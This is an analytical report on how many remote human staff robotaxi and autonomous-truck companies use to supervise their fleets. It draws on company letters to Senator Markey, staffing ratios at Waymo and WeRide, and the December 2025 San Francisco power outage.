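# How many people it takes to supervise fleets of autonomous vehicles and robots

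## What remote supervisors do for vehicles and robots

In a driverless vehicle, hardware and software called an automated driving system replace the human driver. In the United States, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run driverless taxis, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. All four employ office workers, some of Waymo's in other countries, who help when the software cannot handle a situation. Each worker serves many vehicles. Delivery robots and other mobile machines can get help in the same way. A human supervisor is anyone who helps, corrects or watches over several autonomous machines.

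In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked companies how their remote staff work, and seven answered in writing: Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. They describe much the same job under different names ("specialists" at Aurora, "tacticians" at Zoox). The nearest thing to a common vocabulary is *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2023), an industry group attached to SAE, added a best practice on remote assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still use the same word for different tasks and different words for the same task. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which interprets a United Nations vehicle regulation, the drafters acknowledge that they could not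 agree on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean. A proposed amendment would remove that acknowledgement and treat the two terms as meaning the same thing.

### One request from start to finish

In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), gives an example. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The software detects the conflict and sends a remote assistant a request with camera and other sensor data. AVSC calls such a condition a trigger. Some companies set their triggers low. Waymo's letter to Markey describes requests that go out "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so the number of requests does not show how often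 the software fails.

When a request needs a person, Waymo passes it only to an available agent certified for that kind of request. The simplest requests involve checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, while harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate team of senior staff in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Certification affects staffing. If ten people are on duty and only two may suggest paths, only those two can help a car that needs one. AVSC (2026) published guidance on training and qualifying remote assistants in August 2026, nearly three years after its first document.

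While waiting for an answer, a vehicle either keeps driving or stands still. Waymo's vehicles keep driving, and the company says their software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they send a request, which includes a proposed plan. A slow answer can therefore cause no delay if the vehicle is still driving, but it can hold up a passenger, and perhaps traffic, if the vehicle has stopped. Even when the software resolves a request itself, an agent may already have spent time reading it. Waymo did not tell Markey how often that happens.

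The assistant looks at the data and replies. In Foldenauer's example, the assistant confirms that the vehicle may use the shoulder. In a simpler example from SAE International, the vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person recognises it as an empty bag. A Motional agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area.

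The automated driving system then checks the reply against current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject the suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. After replying, the agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request, which can come from any car. If nobody replies, Aurora's trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

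People disagree about how much that last check protects anyone. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that the AVSC document leaves full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle, so frequent requests might be a worry for economies of scale but not for safety. BSI (2023), the British standards body, likewise excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. Shi and colleagues warn that when an assistant marks an area as drivable although the system had detected an object there, the system may ignore that object, and its collision avoidance may fail at that spot. They hold that the assistant must then keep watching. Both positions can be right, because the check should work well against a cyclist whom the sensors track easily but is weaker against the object that prompted the question, which the assistant has just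 told the system to discount.

### Assistance, driving, monitoring and recovery

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle, in response to an event, so that the trip can continue. The automated driving system still does all the driving. In remote driving, the person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the system. The handoff from machine to person therefore transfers a decision in remote assistance and control of the vehicle in remote driving.

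Aurora's trucks receive only remote assistance, because they are designed so that nobody can drive them remotely. The SAE standard's example of remote driving is a delivery vehicle on a closed campus. After a fault forces the vehicle to park at the roadside, a remote driver brings it back to its yard over a wireless link. Tesla allows something similar on public streets as a last resort. Its staff can take direct control of a robotaxi only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla's reason is that the car can get out of a bad position without waiting for a field representative or a first responder.

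Remote assistance is harder to distinguish from remote driving than the definitions suggest. Shi and colleagues separate them by where the person's input enters the vehicle's system for sensing, planning and acting. They call it assistance if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and remote driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An assistant could even turn a steering wheel to show that a car should go around an object, and this would still be assistance as long as the software read the movement only as information about the object. Waymo describes its staff as advisers, but one of its tools may be a borderline case. The tool, which Waymo says nobody has used outside training, lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is off a fast road. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, this is assistance only if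 the command enters at the sensing or planning stage, and Waymo did not specify where it enters.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Koopman rejects this framing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. He is concerned about qualifications, because someone who counts as a driver raises questions about licences and training that an adviser may not. For staffing, the label matters less than how long each vehicle occupies a person.

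Continuous monitoring means watching vehicles without waiting for a request. SAE International distinguishes it from being receptive to an alert, noting that a person who hears a telephone ring has not necessarily been monitoring it. Most of the companies describe staff who respond to alerts. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to cars at will, and Waymo denies that its agents watch vehicles at all. Zoox comes closest to describing monitoring. It wrote that its staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, and it is unclear how closely they watch before then. Monitoring could help when a vehicle has a problem but sends no request, as in Koopman's example of a vehicle that is "driving confused without realizing it".

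Staff recover a vehicle in person when remote help is not enough. Waymo sends a roadside specialist if a car cannot continue on its own, and shows the passenger the specialist's name, picture and position on a map. Motional may send field staff to a car that its remote agents cannot free. Sometimes an outsider moves the car before staff arrive. In Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

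### Why the roles scale differently

A monitor is occupied for the whole shift, even when nothing happens, while an assistant is occupied only from when a request arrives until the answer goes out. A hypothetical fleet with 200 vehicles on the road for one hour illustrates how much difference this makes.

| Role | Work in the hour (invented figures) | People busy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 100 requests, 1 minute each | 1.7 |
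| Remote driving | 1 drive of 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| Continuous monitoring | 1 person for every 10 vehicles, all hour | 20 |
| Recovery on the spot | 1 call-out of 45 minutes, travel included | 0.8 |

If the fleet doubles while better software halves the requests from each vehicle, assistance still keeps 1.7 people busy, but monitoring needs 40. Better software reduces the time spent watching only if the company also lets each person watch more vehicles. Waymo similarly wrote in its letter that its requests do not grow in proportion to miles driven, since the number per mile has fallen. Monitoring staff depends on fan-out, the number of machines one person can effectively supervise, which researchers have measured in experiments.

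Remote driving occupies one person for as long as it lasts, so it uses little labour overall only while it is rare. Recovery is also rare, but in the example a single call-out uses nearly half as much labour as all hundred requests. Most of that time is spent travelling. A company also cannot pool roadside crews across cities the way it can pool remote assistants, who can help a car in Texas and then one in California from an office in Arizona.

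The number of supervisors needed also depends on the level of automation. The robotaxis and trucks described here are at SAE International's Level 4, so the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. At Level 3, a person has to take over when the system prompts them, perhaps within several seconds, though the standard allows that person to be remote. A company that ran Level 3 vehicles with no one on board would have to keep a person ready for each vehicle, or risk two vehicles needing the same person at once.

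### Staffing ratio, request rate and response time

The staffing ratio is the number of vehicles per supervisor on duty, counting either all the vehicles a company owns or only those in service. Suppose a company owns 300 cars and at noon has 200 on the road and five supervisors on duty. The ratio is 60 to one by ownership and 40 to one by service. At four in the morning, with 50 cars on the road and two supervisors on duty, the ratio rises to 150 to one by ownership but falls to 25 to one by service. Only the ratio by service tracks the supervisors' workload. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares about 70 agents on duty with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which gives a ratio by ownership.

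A ratio is also hard to interpret without the request rate, which is how often one vehicle sends a request, per hour or per mile. A car that averages 20 mph and sends a request every 40 miles sends one every two hours, the rate in the table above. Handling time is how long each request occupies a person. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and agents who answer faster may well make more mistakes when a scene is hard to read. Multiplying request rate by handling time and summing over the fleet gives the offered load, which is the average number of people kept busy and the starting point for queueing calculations.

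Response time runs from the vehicle's request to the person's answer, and it includes waiting for a free person, reading the scene and deciding. Latency is the time the signal takes to travel. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, against an average response time of "a matter of seconds". Even a round trip to a centre abroad takes only about half a second, so people account for most of the delay. Latency matters much more for remote driving, because every steering correction has to cross the link while the car is moving. Waymo gives this sensitivity to latency as a reason for not using remote driving.

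Markey had also asked for the worst case, but Waymo gave only medians and averages. That omission matters for staff who serve many vehicles, because an average over many ordinary hours can hide the few minutes when a large part of the fleet sends requests at once.

### When many vehicles stop safely at once

When a driverless vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This may mean leaving the traffic lane, but stopping in the vehicle's current path also meets the definition. Waymo likewise tells passengers that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. AVSC (2025) has since published a taxonomy of stopped conditions to clarify the terms.

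The definition looks at crash risk, but Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that stopping also assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. On a block surrounded by narrow streets, with one lane in each direction and parked cars along both kerbs, drivers can get past one stopped robotaxi by waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic. If a second robotaxi stops opposite the first, that street is closed and drivers have to go around the block. If ten stop within the same minute because of one shared cause, several streets close at once and the route around the block is closed too. An ambulance then cannot get through, even though each vehicle has lowered its own risk of a crash.

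The remote staff get ten requests at once. With two assistants and one minute per request, the last cars wait five minutes for an answer, and an answer doesn't help a car stuck behind another stopped car. If the cars all stopped because they lost their data connection, no answers arrive, and roadside crews have to reach them through the streets the cars are blocking.

Tandon and colleagues report that in 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped in travel lanes at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood of narrow streets, where they bunched together and could not clear the road. A later blackout in San Francisco produced the same pattern.

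## What companies have disclosed about their remote staff

Waymo kept the size of its remote staff confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. At a congressional hearing that month, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to give the number, Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reported. On 17 February the company disclosed that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time. None of the other six companies that answered Senator Markey gave a headcount. May Mobility came closest, with "a relatively small number".

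### The seven answers

Aurora and Waymo replied to Senator Edward J. Markey on 17 February, four other companies on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. Markey's staff then asked follow-up questions, and his office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the letters with the later correspondence.

| Company | Remote staff and fleet size | Where the staff work | One-way latency | Remote driving | Not given |
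|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Neither | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | None | No | Request rate, latency, staffing rules |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" of staff | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No | Request rate, incidents, internal policies |
| Motional | Neither | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No | Request rate, staffing rules |
| Nuro | Neither | United States, cities not named | 200 ms | No | Request rate, staffing rules |
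| Tesla | Neither | Austin; Palo Alto, California | None | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Request rate, latency, incidents, internal policies |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty; over 3,000 cars | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No | Request rate, staffing ratios, incident logs, worst-case latency |
| Zoox | Neither | Several US centres, cities not named | Worst case 333 ms | No | Request rate, staffing rules |

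The latency column mixes several kinds of measurement. Waymo gave medians, Zoox gave a worst case, and Motional gave a separate figure for each direction. Information takes 300 milliseconds to reach Motional's agents and their advice takes 80 to return, probably because the first trip carries camera images. Markey's office thinks the spread suggests that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has found an equivalent threshold for remote assistance. That research therefore applies mainly to Tesla, the only one of the seven whose staff can drive a car remotely, and Tesla gave no latency figure. It told Markey that a car accepts direct input only from a standstill, and only after checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition.

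Waymo defended its use of overseas staff by telling Markey that physical distance affects latency much less than network distance does, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office correctly answered that Waymo's delay is two-thirds higher abroad than at home, but the difference is a tenth of a second in a response that takes seconds. The office's objection about licences seems more serious. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, so they have never had to pass an American test. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. At the other six companies, every remote assistant holds a US licence, except for a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

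*Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* (Thubron) describes a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission in which Tesla claimed that its American staff know the road rules better and have better network connections than Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Tesla also claimed that it rarely uses remote help and that Waymo's cars get guidance more often. Neither company publishes how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't check that claim. The filing describes drivers inside Tesla's cars as well as remote operators, and a company with a person in the car depends much less on its remote staff.

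The number of people on duty is much smaller than the number on the payroll. Waymo needs nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week to keep 70 positions filled day and night (11,760 hours a week), before allowing for holidays and sickness. The ratio is almost the same at Aurora, where specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three. They average 42 hours a week, so it takes four of them to keep one desk staffed around the clock. Breaks add to the total. May Mobility's agents get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch, so they work 6 hours 55 minutes in a stretch of 8 hours 15 minutes. The company would need about 19% more people than desks to keep every desk staffed throughout. A company could quote either its payroll or the number of people on duty, depending on whether it wanted to look generous with staff or efficient.

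Zoox gave the most useful answer about what happens when staff run short. It tracks how busy its tacticians are in real time, and if necessary it brings in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Of the seven companies, only Zoox described reducing its fleet to match its staffing. Bringing in more people works only if they are already trained. Motional's training, for example, takes about 60 days, so the company could not cover a sudden shortage by hiring.

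### Waymo's figures per agent

In a letter to Markey, Waymo gave the two numbers needed to calculate a staffing ratio but listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential. Futurism calculated "41 or so" vehicles per agent. *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), an article in the Swedish electronics trade paper Elektroniktidningen, reports that the newsletter AV Market Strategist calculated 43. The second figure is correct. Waymo also published its weekly miles and rides, from which two more ratios can be calculated.

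| February 2026 | Whole company | Per agent on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles owned | 3,000 | 43 |
| Miles driven per hour (4 million a week) | 23,800 | 340 |
| Rides per hour (400,000 a week) | 2,380 | 34 |

The ratio of 43 cars per agent counts all 3,000 cars in the fleet, many of which are parked, charging or in a depot at any given moment. The mileage allows a rough estimate of how many are on the road. If cars in service average 20 mph including stops, which is an assumption, then covering 23,800 miles an hour takes about 1,190 cars, which is two-fifths of the fleet, or 17 cars per agent. At 15 mph it would take about 1,590 cars, or 23 per agent. The ratio of 43 therefore probably overstates the average number of cars each agent serves by a factor of about two.

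The division also treats all 70 agents as interchangeable, but they include the senior team that handles collisions, which Waymo calls the Event Response Team. Waymo did not say how many of the 70 belong to it. The whole team works in the United States, as do about half of all agents, so it is unlikely to have more than about 35 people on duty. At that extreme, 35 agents would handle everything else, and the ratio by ownership would be 86 to one. Certification divides the remaining agents further.

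The number of cars per agent at peak times is harder to estimate. Waymo says it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, yet it describes its staff as about 70 "at any given time". If staffing is constant, each agent would serve 34 cars in service instead of 17 when evening traffic is twice the average, and about four when traffic before dawn is a quarter of the average. Waymo's example shifts (5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm, 9 pm to 6 am) overlap for an hour three times a day, which helps with changeovers but not with an evening rush.

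The 340 miles an hour is a better guide to an agent's workload than the 34 rides an hour, because a car without a passenger can still get stuck behind a delivery van and need help. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The rides figure is the better guide to the income that pays for the agent.

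The ratio doesn't support the company's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time, as Futurism took it to, because the software does the driving however often it asks for advice. The published figures do limit how often agents can help. Seventy people have 252,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour, or just under 11 seconds for each of the 23,800 miles. If an average request took 10 seconds of an agent's time, the staff could handle at most about one request a mile, even if no agent was ever idle. At 30 seconds a request, the limit would be one every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, possibly much lower, because a company that wants quick answers has to keep some of its agents waiting for work.

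All of these figures describe February 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas but did not publish exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service. Hubbard counts about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, nearly as many as the company's total for all cities in February. Waymo has probably hired more agents since February, so dividing an autumn fleet or ride count by February's 70 agents would overstate their productivity.

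### Ratios from China

WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, voluntarily tells investors, who want labour costs to fall, how many vehicles each remote assistant covers. On its earnings call of 23 March, WeRide (2026) said that the ratio in China had gone from one person for 10 vehicles in 2024 to one for 40. On the next call, on 13 May, WeRide (2026) repeated the figure and added that abroad it was "not 1:40 yet". Elektroniktidningen reports, probably from the same newsletter, that WeRide had one operator for every three cars in Saudi Arabia and that Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, had one for every 20.

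| Company and place | Vehicles per remote worker | Origin of the figure | Vehicles counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, worldwide, February 2026 | 43 | Division of two published numbers | Owned |
| WeRide, China, 2024 | 10 | Company statement | Not stated |
| WeRide, China, March and May 2026 | 40 | Company statement | Not stated |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia, spring 2026 | 3 | Elektroniktidningen | Not stated |
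| Pony.ai, spring 2026 | 20 | Elektroniktidningen | Not stated |

WeRide's ratio of 40 cars per person on duty is close to Waymo's 43, and Elektroniktidningen rates the two companies as level but cautions that their services differ in many details. One difference is how much the cars drive. WeRide's cars in China averaged about 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres each. If the ratio covers the whole fleet and the staff work around the clock, each person on duty supports about 25 trips and 78 passenger miles an hour. Each Waymo agent supports 34 rides and 340 miles an hour, or perhaps 170 miles with passengers if half the miles are empty. On those assumptions, a Waymo agent covers at least twice the distance. The gap is smaller if WeRide counts only cars in service, but it has not said whether it does.

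It is also unclear whether WeRide's figure always refers to the same job. In March the company spoke of "remote assistance", but in May its finance chief, Jennifer Li, called the same figure the "remote safety officer ratio". Watching forty cars would be far more work than only answering requests from them.

The ratio matters to WeRide because its fares are low. A 5-kilometre trip at about 2 yuan per kilometre brings in about 10 yuan. With one person for 10 cars, each car uses 2.4 hours of staff time a day, or 9.6 minutes per trip at 15 trips a day. With one for 40, that falls to 2.4 minutes. If staff time costs 30 yuan an hour (an invented wage), remote staff cost 4.80 yuan per trip at the old ratio and 1.20 yuan at the new one. Going to 80 cars per person would save only another 0.60 yuan per trip, so WeRide has already made most of the available saving.

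WeRide told investors that the total cost of ownership of its Chinese fleet had fallen by about 38%. The better ratio contributed to the drop, as did cheaper vehicles and similar gains for a role it calls the "grid operator", but the company did not say how much each contributed. In its written results, WeRide credited the change in ratio to an upgraded remote assistance system and to simulation software that helps its cars handle rare situations. Both explanations are plausible, but a company can also reach one to 40 by giving each person more cars and accepting slower responses. WeRide did not publish a request rate or response time that would rule this out.

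The Saudi figure shows that a ratio may be a poor measure of the technology. A new service with six cars and two people on shift has three cars per person, even if the cars rarely need help, because a company can't schedule a fraction of a person. Small fleets have low ratios for that reason alone, so some of WeRide's improvement in China may come from growth. Its robotaxi fleet there passed 800 cars by March and reached about 1,000 by the end of April.

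### Why no company gave a request rate

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles start a remote assistance session, per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's plan. No company gave a number for either. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes continually as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way of measuring it, so the figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo called its rate a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing. Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter. Zoox did not mention frequency or explain why.

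Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car past unusual stationary obstacles, and that by 2026 the share was about 6%. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If there were 100 interactions in 2022 and the ten that didn't concern obstacles stayed constant, the total would have fallen to about 11. But the total could equally have stayed at 100, with the other kinds growing from ten to 94.

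Markey's office argues that the refusals hide the "true level of autonomy" of the vehicles, since a car that often needs human guidance is less autonomous than its maker claims. The office singles out Tesla because Tesla's staff can drive the cars and because the company sells a product called Full Self-Driving that requires constant human supervision. The office does not address May Mobility's point about comparability, which has some merit. Waymo's cars have a low threshold for asking for help, so a ranking by request rate would put Waymo behind a rival whose cars ask only when stuck, although asking early may well be safer.

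That is a reason to define the measure rather than withhold it. The same regulators already collect crash reports from these companies under a common federal order, and Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they let the public read their descriptions of each crash without redactions. A competitor could use the current request rate to judge a company's progress, so the trade-secret argument is stronger for that rate than for one that is a year old. Waymo has the data, since it wrote that it keeps detailed figures by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

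Waymo's main argument is that the number of requests its cars send to remote staff means little, because the cars resolve most of them alone. Suppose the cars send 1,000 requests. In 800 cases, the car works out what to do before an answer arrives. In the other 200, an agent gives advice, which the car follows 150 times. Waymo could truthfully report 1,000 requests, 200 answers or 150 cases in which a car followed advice, and each figure would give a different impression of how much the cars rely on remote staff.

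None of the three gives the workload, which also depends on how many of the 800 an agent had opened before the car moved on. If agents had opened 500 of them and spent five seconds on each, that would have taken 2,500 seconds, compared with 3,000 seconds for the 200 answered requests at 15 seconds each. Requests that the car settles alone could then account for nearly half the work. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company planning its staff has to count the requests that agents open. Markey asked what share of sessions change the plan. An answer would have dealt with much of Waymo's objection, but Waymo declined to answer that part too.

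When cars solve their own problems, this also affects Waymo's average response time. The company measures from a request to the delivery of advice, so requests that never receive advice are presumably left out. A slow agent gives the car longer to resolve the problem, so many of the slowest cases may be missing from the average. But the remaining requests are those the car could not settle quickly, and they may take a person longer to read. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which effect is larger without the full distribution of response times.

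### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo also cites an audit in response to doubts about its remote staff. In 2025 it had the certification organisation TÜV SÜD examine its remote assistance programme. According to Waymo's letter, auditors spent several days watching training and daily work at one of its remote assistance facilities. They assessed cybersecurity, whether the training and working practices were robust and safe, and whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The auditors concluded that Waymo's policies and practices follow the AVSC best practice, and Waymo believes it is the first company to undergo such an audit.

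The audit is outside evidence on Koopman's claim that Waymo has remote drivers, but it depends on the definitions in the AVSC document, which Aurora told Markey it had "led the charge" to create. The auditors also visited only one of four centres. In its letter, Waymo mentions no check of how often agents give wrong answers, how long cars wait at busy times, or whether 70 people are enough when many cars need help at once. An auditor could find every procedure in order at a centre with too few staff. The best practice also does not guarantee that agents give correct advice. Markey's office cites a case, from a federal investigation, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

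### Labour outside the ratio

A taxi driver also cleans the cab, refuels it, deals with sick passengers and waits for the police after a crash. When a company removes the driver, other people have to do that work. Leah Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston of George Washington University used occupation data, direct observation and interviews to trace where it goes, in a 2026 study in *Systems Engineering*. They found that some tasks spread across several roles, others merge into a new or larger job, and the automated system creates further jobs. They did not estimate how many people the industry will employ. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises the study.

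In an earlier study, published in *Transport Policy* in 2024, Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston modeled robotaxi staffing using company and regulatory documents, observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. Salvador reports that their models suggest robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% compared with traditional taxis, leaving 24 to 43 of every 100 jobs. Waymo's ratio, applied to 100 cars, gives little more than two remote agents. The comparison is rough because the two sources count staff differently, but it suggests that remote assistants are at most a tenth of the people a robotaxi service needs. The study's range depends on assumed staffing ratios and has not been confirmed by any company's payroll.

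Waymo made a similar point in its own favour when it told Markey that the number of remote agents "pales in comparison" with the local jobs its operations partners provide, including mechanics, electricians, security guards and service specialists who get cars ready for passengers. Some of that work is unpleasant. For *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026), Reist interviewed a depot worker who cleans up after Waymo's passengers. Such jobs grow with the number of cars and rides, and better driving software does little to reduce them. If depot staff spent 20 minutes a day cleaning each car and plugging it in, 3,000 cars would need 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 42 people working at any moment, compared with Waymo's 70 remote agents. Repairs, towing and roadside help would add to that.

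Who employs these people also affects what a company reports. Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through vendors, and its partners hire most of the depot staff. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving software while partners own and operate the vehicles, so a cleaner in Abu Dhabi is unlikely to appear in any WeRide figure. Companies can also classify the same role differently. Waymo counts its Event Response Team among the 70, but another company might count the same people as customer support or field operations and report a higher ratio for the same work.

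In the 2024 cost model, labour was still a large expense for robotaxis, although their estimated operating costs were lower than those of traditional taxis. The factors that mattered most were how much of the day each car is in use and how many miles it drives in a year. In a fleet of 100 cars, raising the ratio from 43 to 86 cars per remote worker would remove little more than one remote worker per shift, whereas doubling WeRide's old ratio of 10 would have removed five. A company whose cars drive nearly half their miles empty may gain more from finding passengers than from raising the ratio further.

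## Incidents in which remote help was late or wrong

Companies publish neither their request rates nor their longest response times, so outsiders learn most about remote help under strain from incidents. These are a biased sample, because people report a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance but not the thousands of requests that agents answered correctly within seconds. Readers can learn from one case that a failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Accounts also vary with who reconstructed the events, because a company defending its permit and a city asking for tighter rules will notice different things.

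### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the city advised residents to stay at home. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, later asked how the cars had behaved. Waymo (2026) replied on 30 January. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's account two weeks later. The agency wrote it with the city's emergency management, fire and police departments. The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the evening and are compatible.

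| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 14:20 | First fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 15:00 | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's first-responder hotline | SFMTA |
| About 17:00 | Requests to remote staff far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
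| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo on the way | SFMTA |
| 17:32 | City tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | City receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars | SFMTA |

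Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first asks a remote agent to confirm that the car may cross. Waymo's cars usually keep driving while they wait for an answer from an agent, but they stay where they are while waiting for this confirmation. Waymo reported in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that a concentrated spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. It did not say how many requests there were or how long cars waited for answers.

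Waymo disclosed 1,593 stoppages in those eleven hours. The commission counts a stoppage when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautioned that its total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each case could show whether the car had needed help. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it counts in both figures.

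There were also more stoppages than cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is nearly twice the number of Waymos in the area, and the average was about two stoppages per car.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to city officials, people moved more than 60 cars. The 96% would include a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving off, so it doesn't show that the delays were short. Waymo kept the durations confidential, but the commission counted only stops of at least two minutes, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars.

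The city found 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them covered more than one car. In seven, stopped Waymos blocked buses or trams run by Muni, the city's public transport system, and one was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the real number of incidents was much higher because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. It also acknowledged that the records cannot cleanly separate the effects of stopped robotaxis from those of the outage itself.

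Fire department records show three cases in which a Waymo obstructed an emergency response. The longest delay was for an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo about it at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. Neither the city nor Waymo reported whether the delay harmed anyone. At the Grant Avenue fire, the city had sent its avoid-the-area message twice, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message.

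Dispatchers made 31 calls to the first-responder hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes, but the records do not show whether those callers got through quickly or gave up. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The accounts differ on when the trouble started. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours and that the surge came at about 5 pm. By then firefighters had moved one car and dispatchers had been calling for about two hours. Those early cars may have stopped for other reasons, such as the emergency around the substation, but they were still a warning. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four.

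### Why a harmless precaution failed

Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment out of caution, and the check made sense for a small fleet. On an ordinary day, a car that reaches a broken traffic light sends one question to a remote agent, who looks at the camera images and says yes. The car crosses a little later than it would have otherwise, but the agent may catch the rare case in which the software has misread the junction.

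A shared pool of agents works because most cars do not need help at the same time. That condition failed during the power cut, when hundreds of cars faced the same problem on the same evening. Each car also had reason to request help repeatedly, since crossings averaged more than eight per car, and an agent's answer to one car apparently did not carry over to the next car at the same junction.

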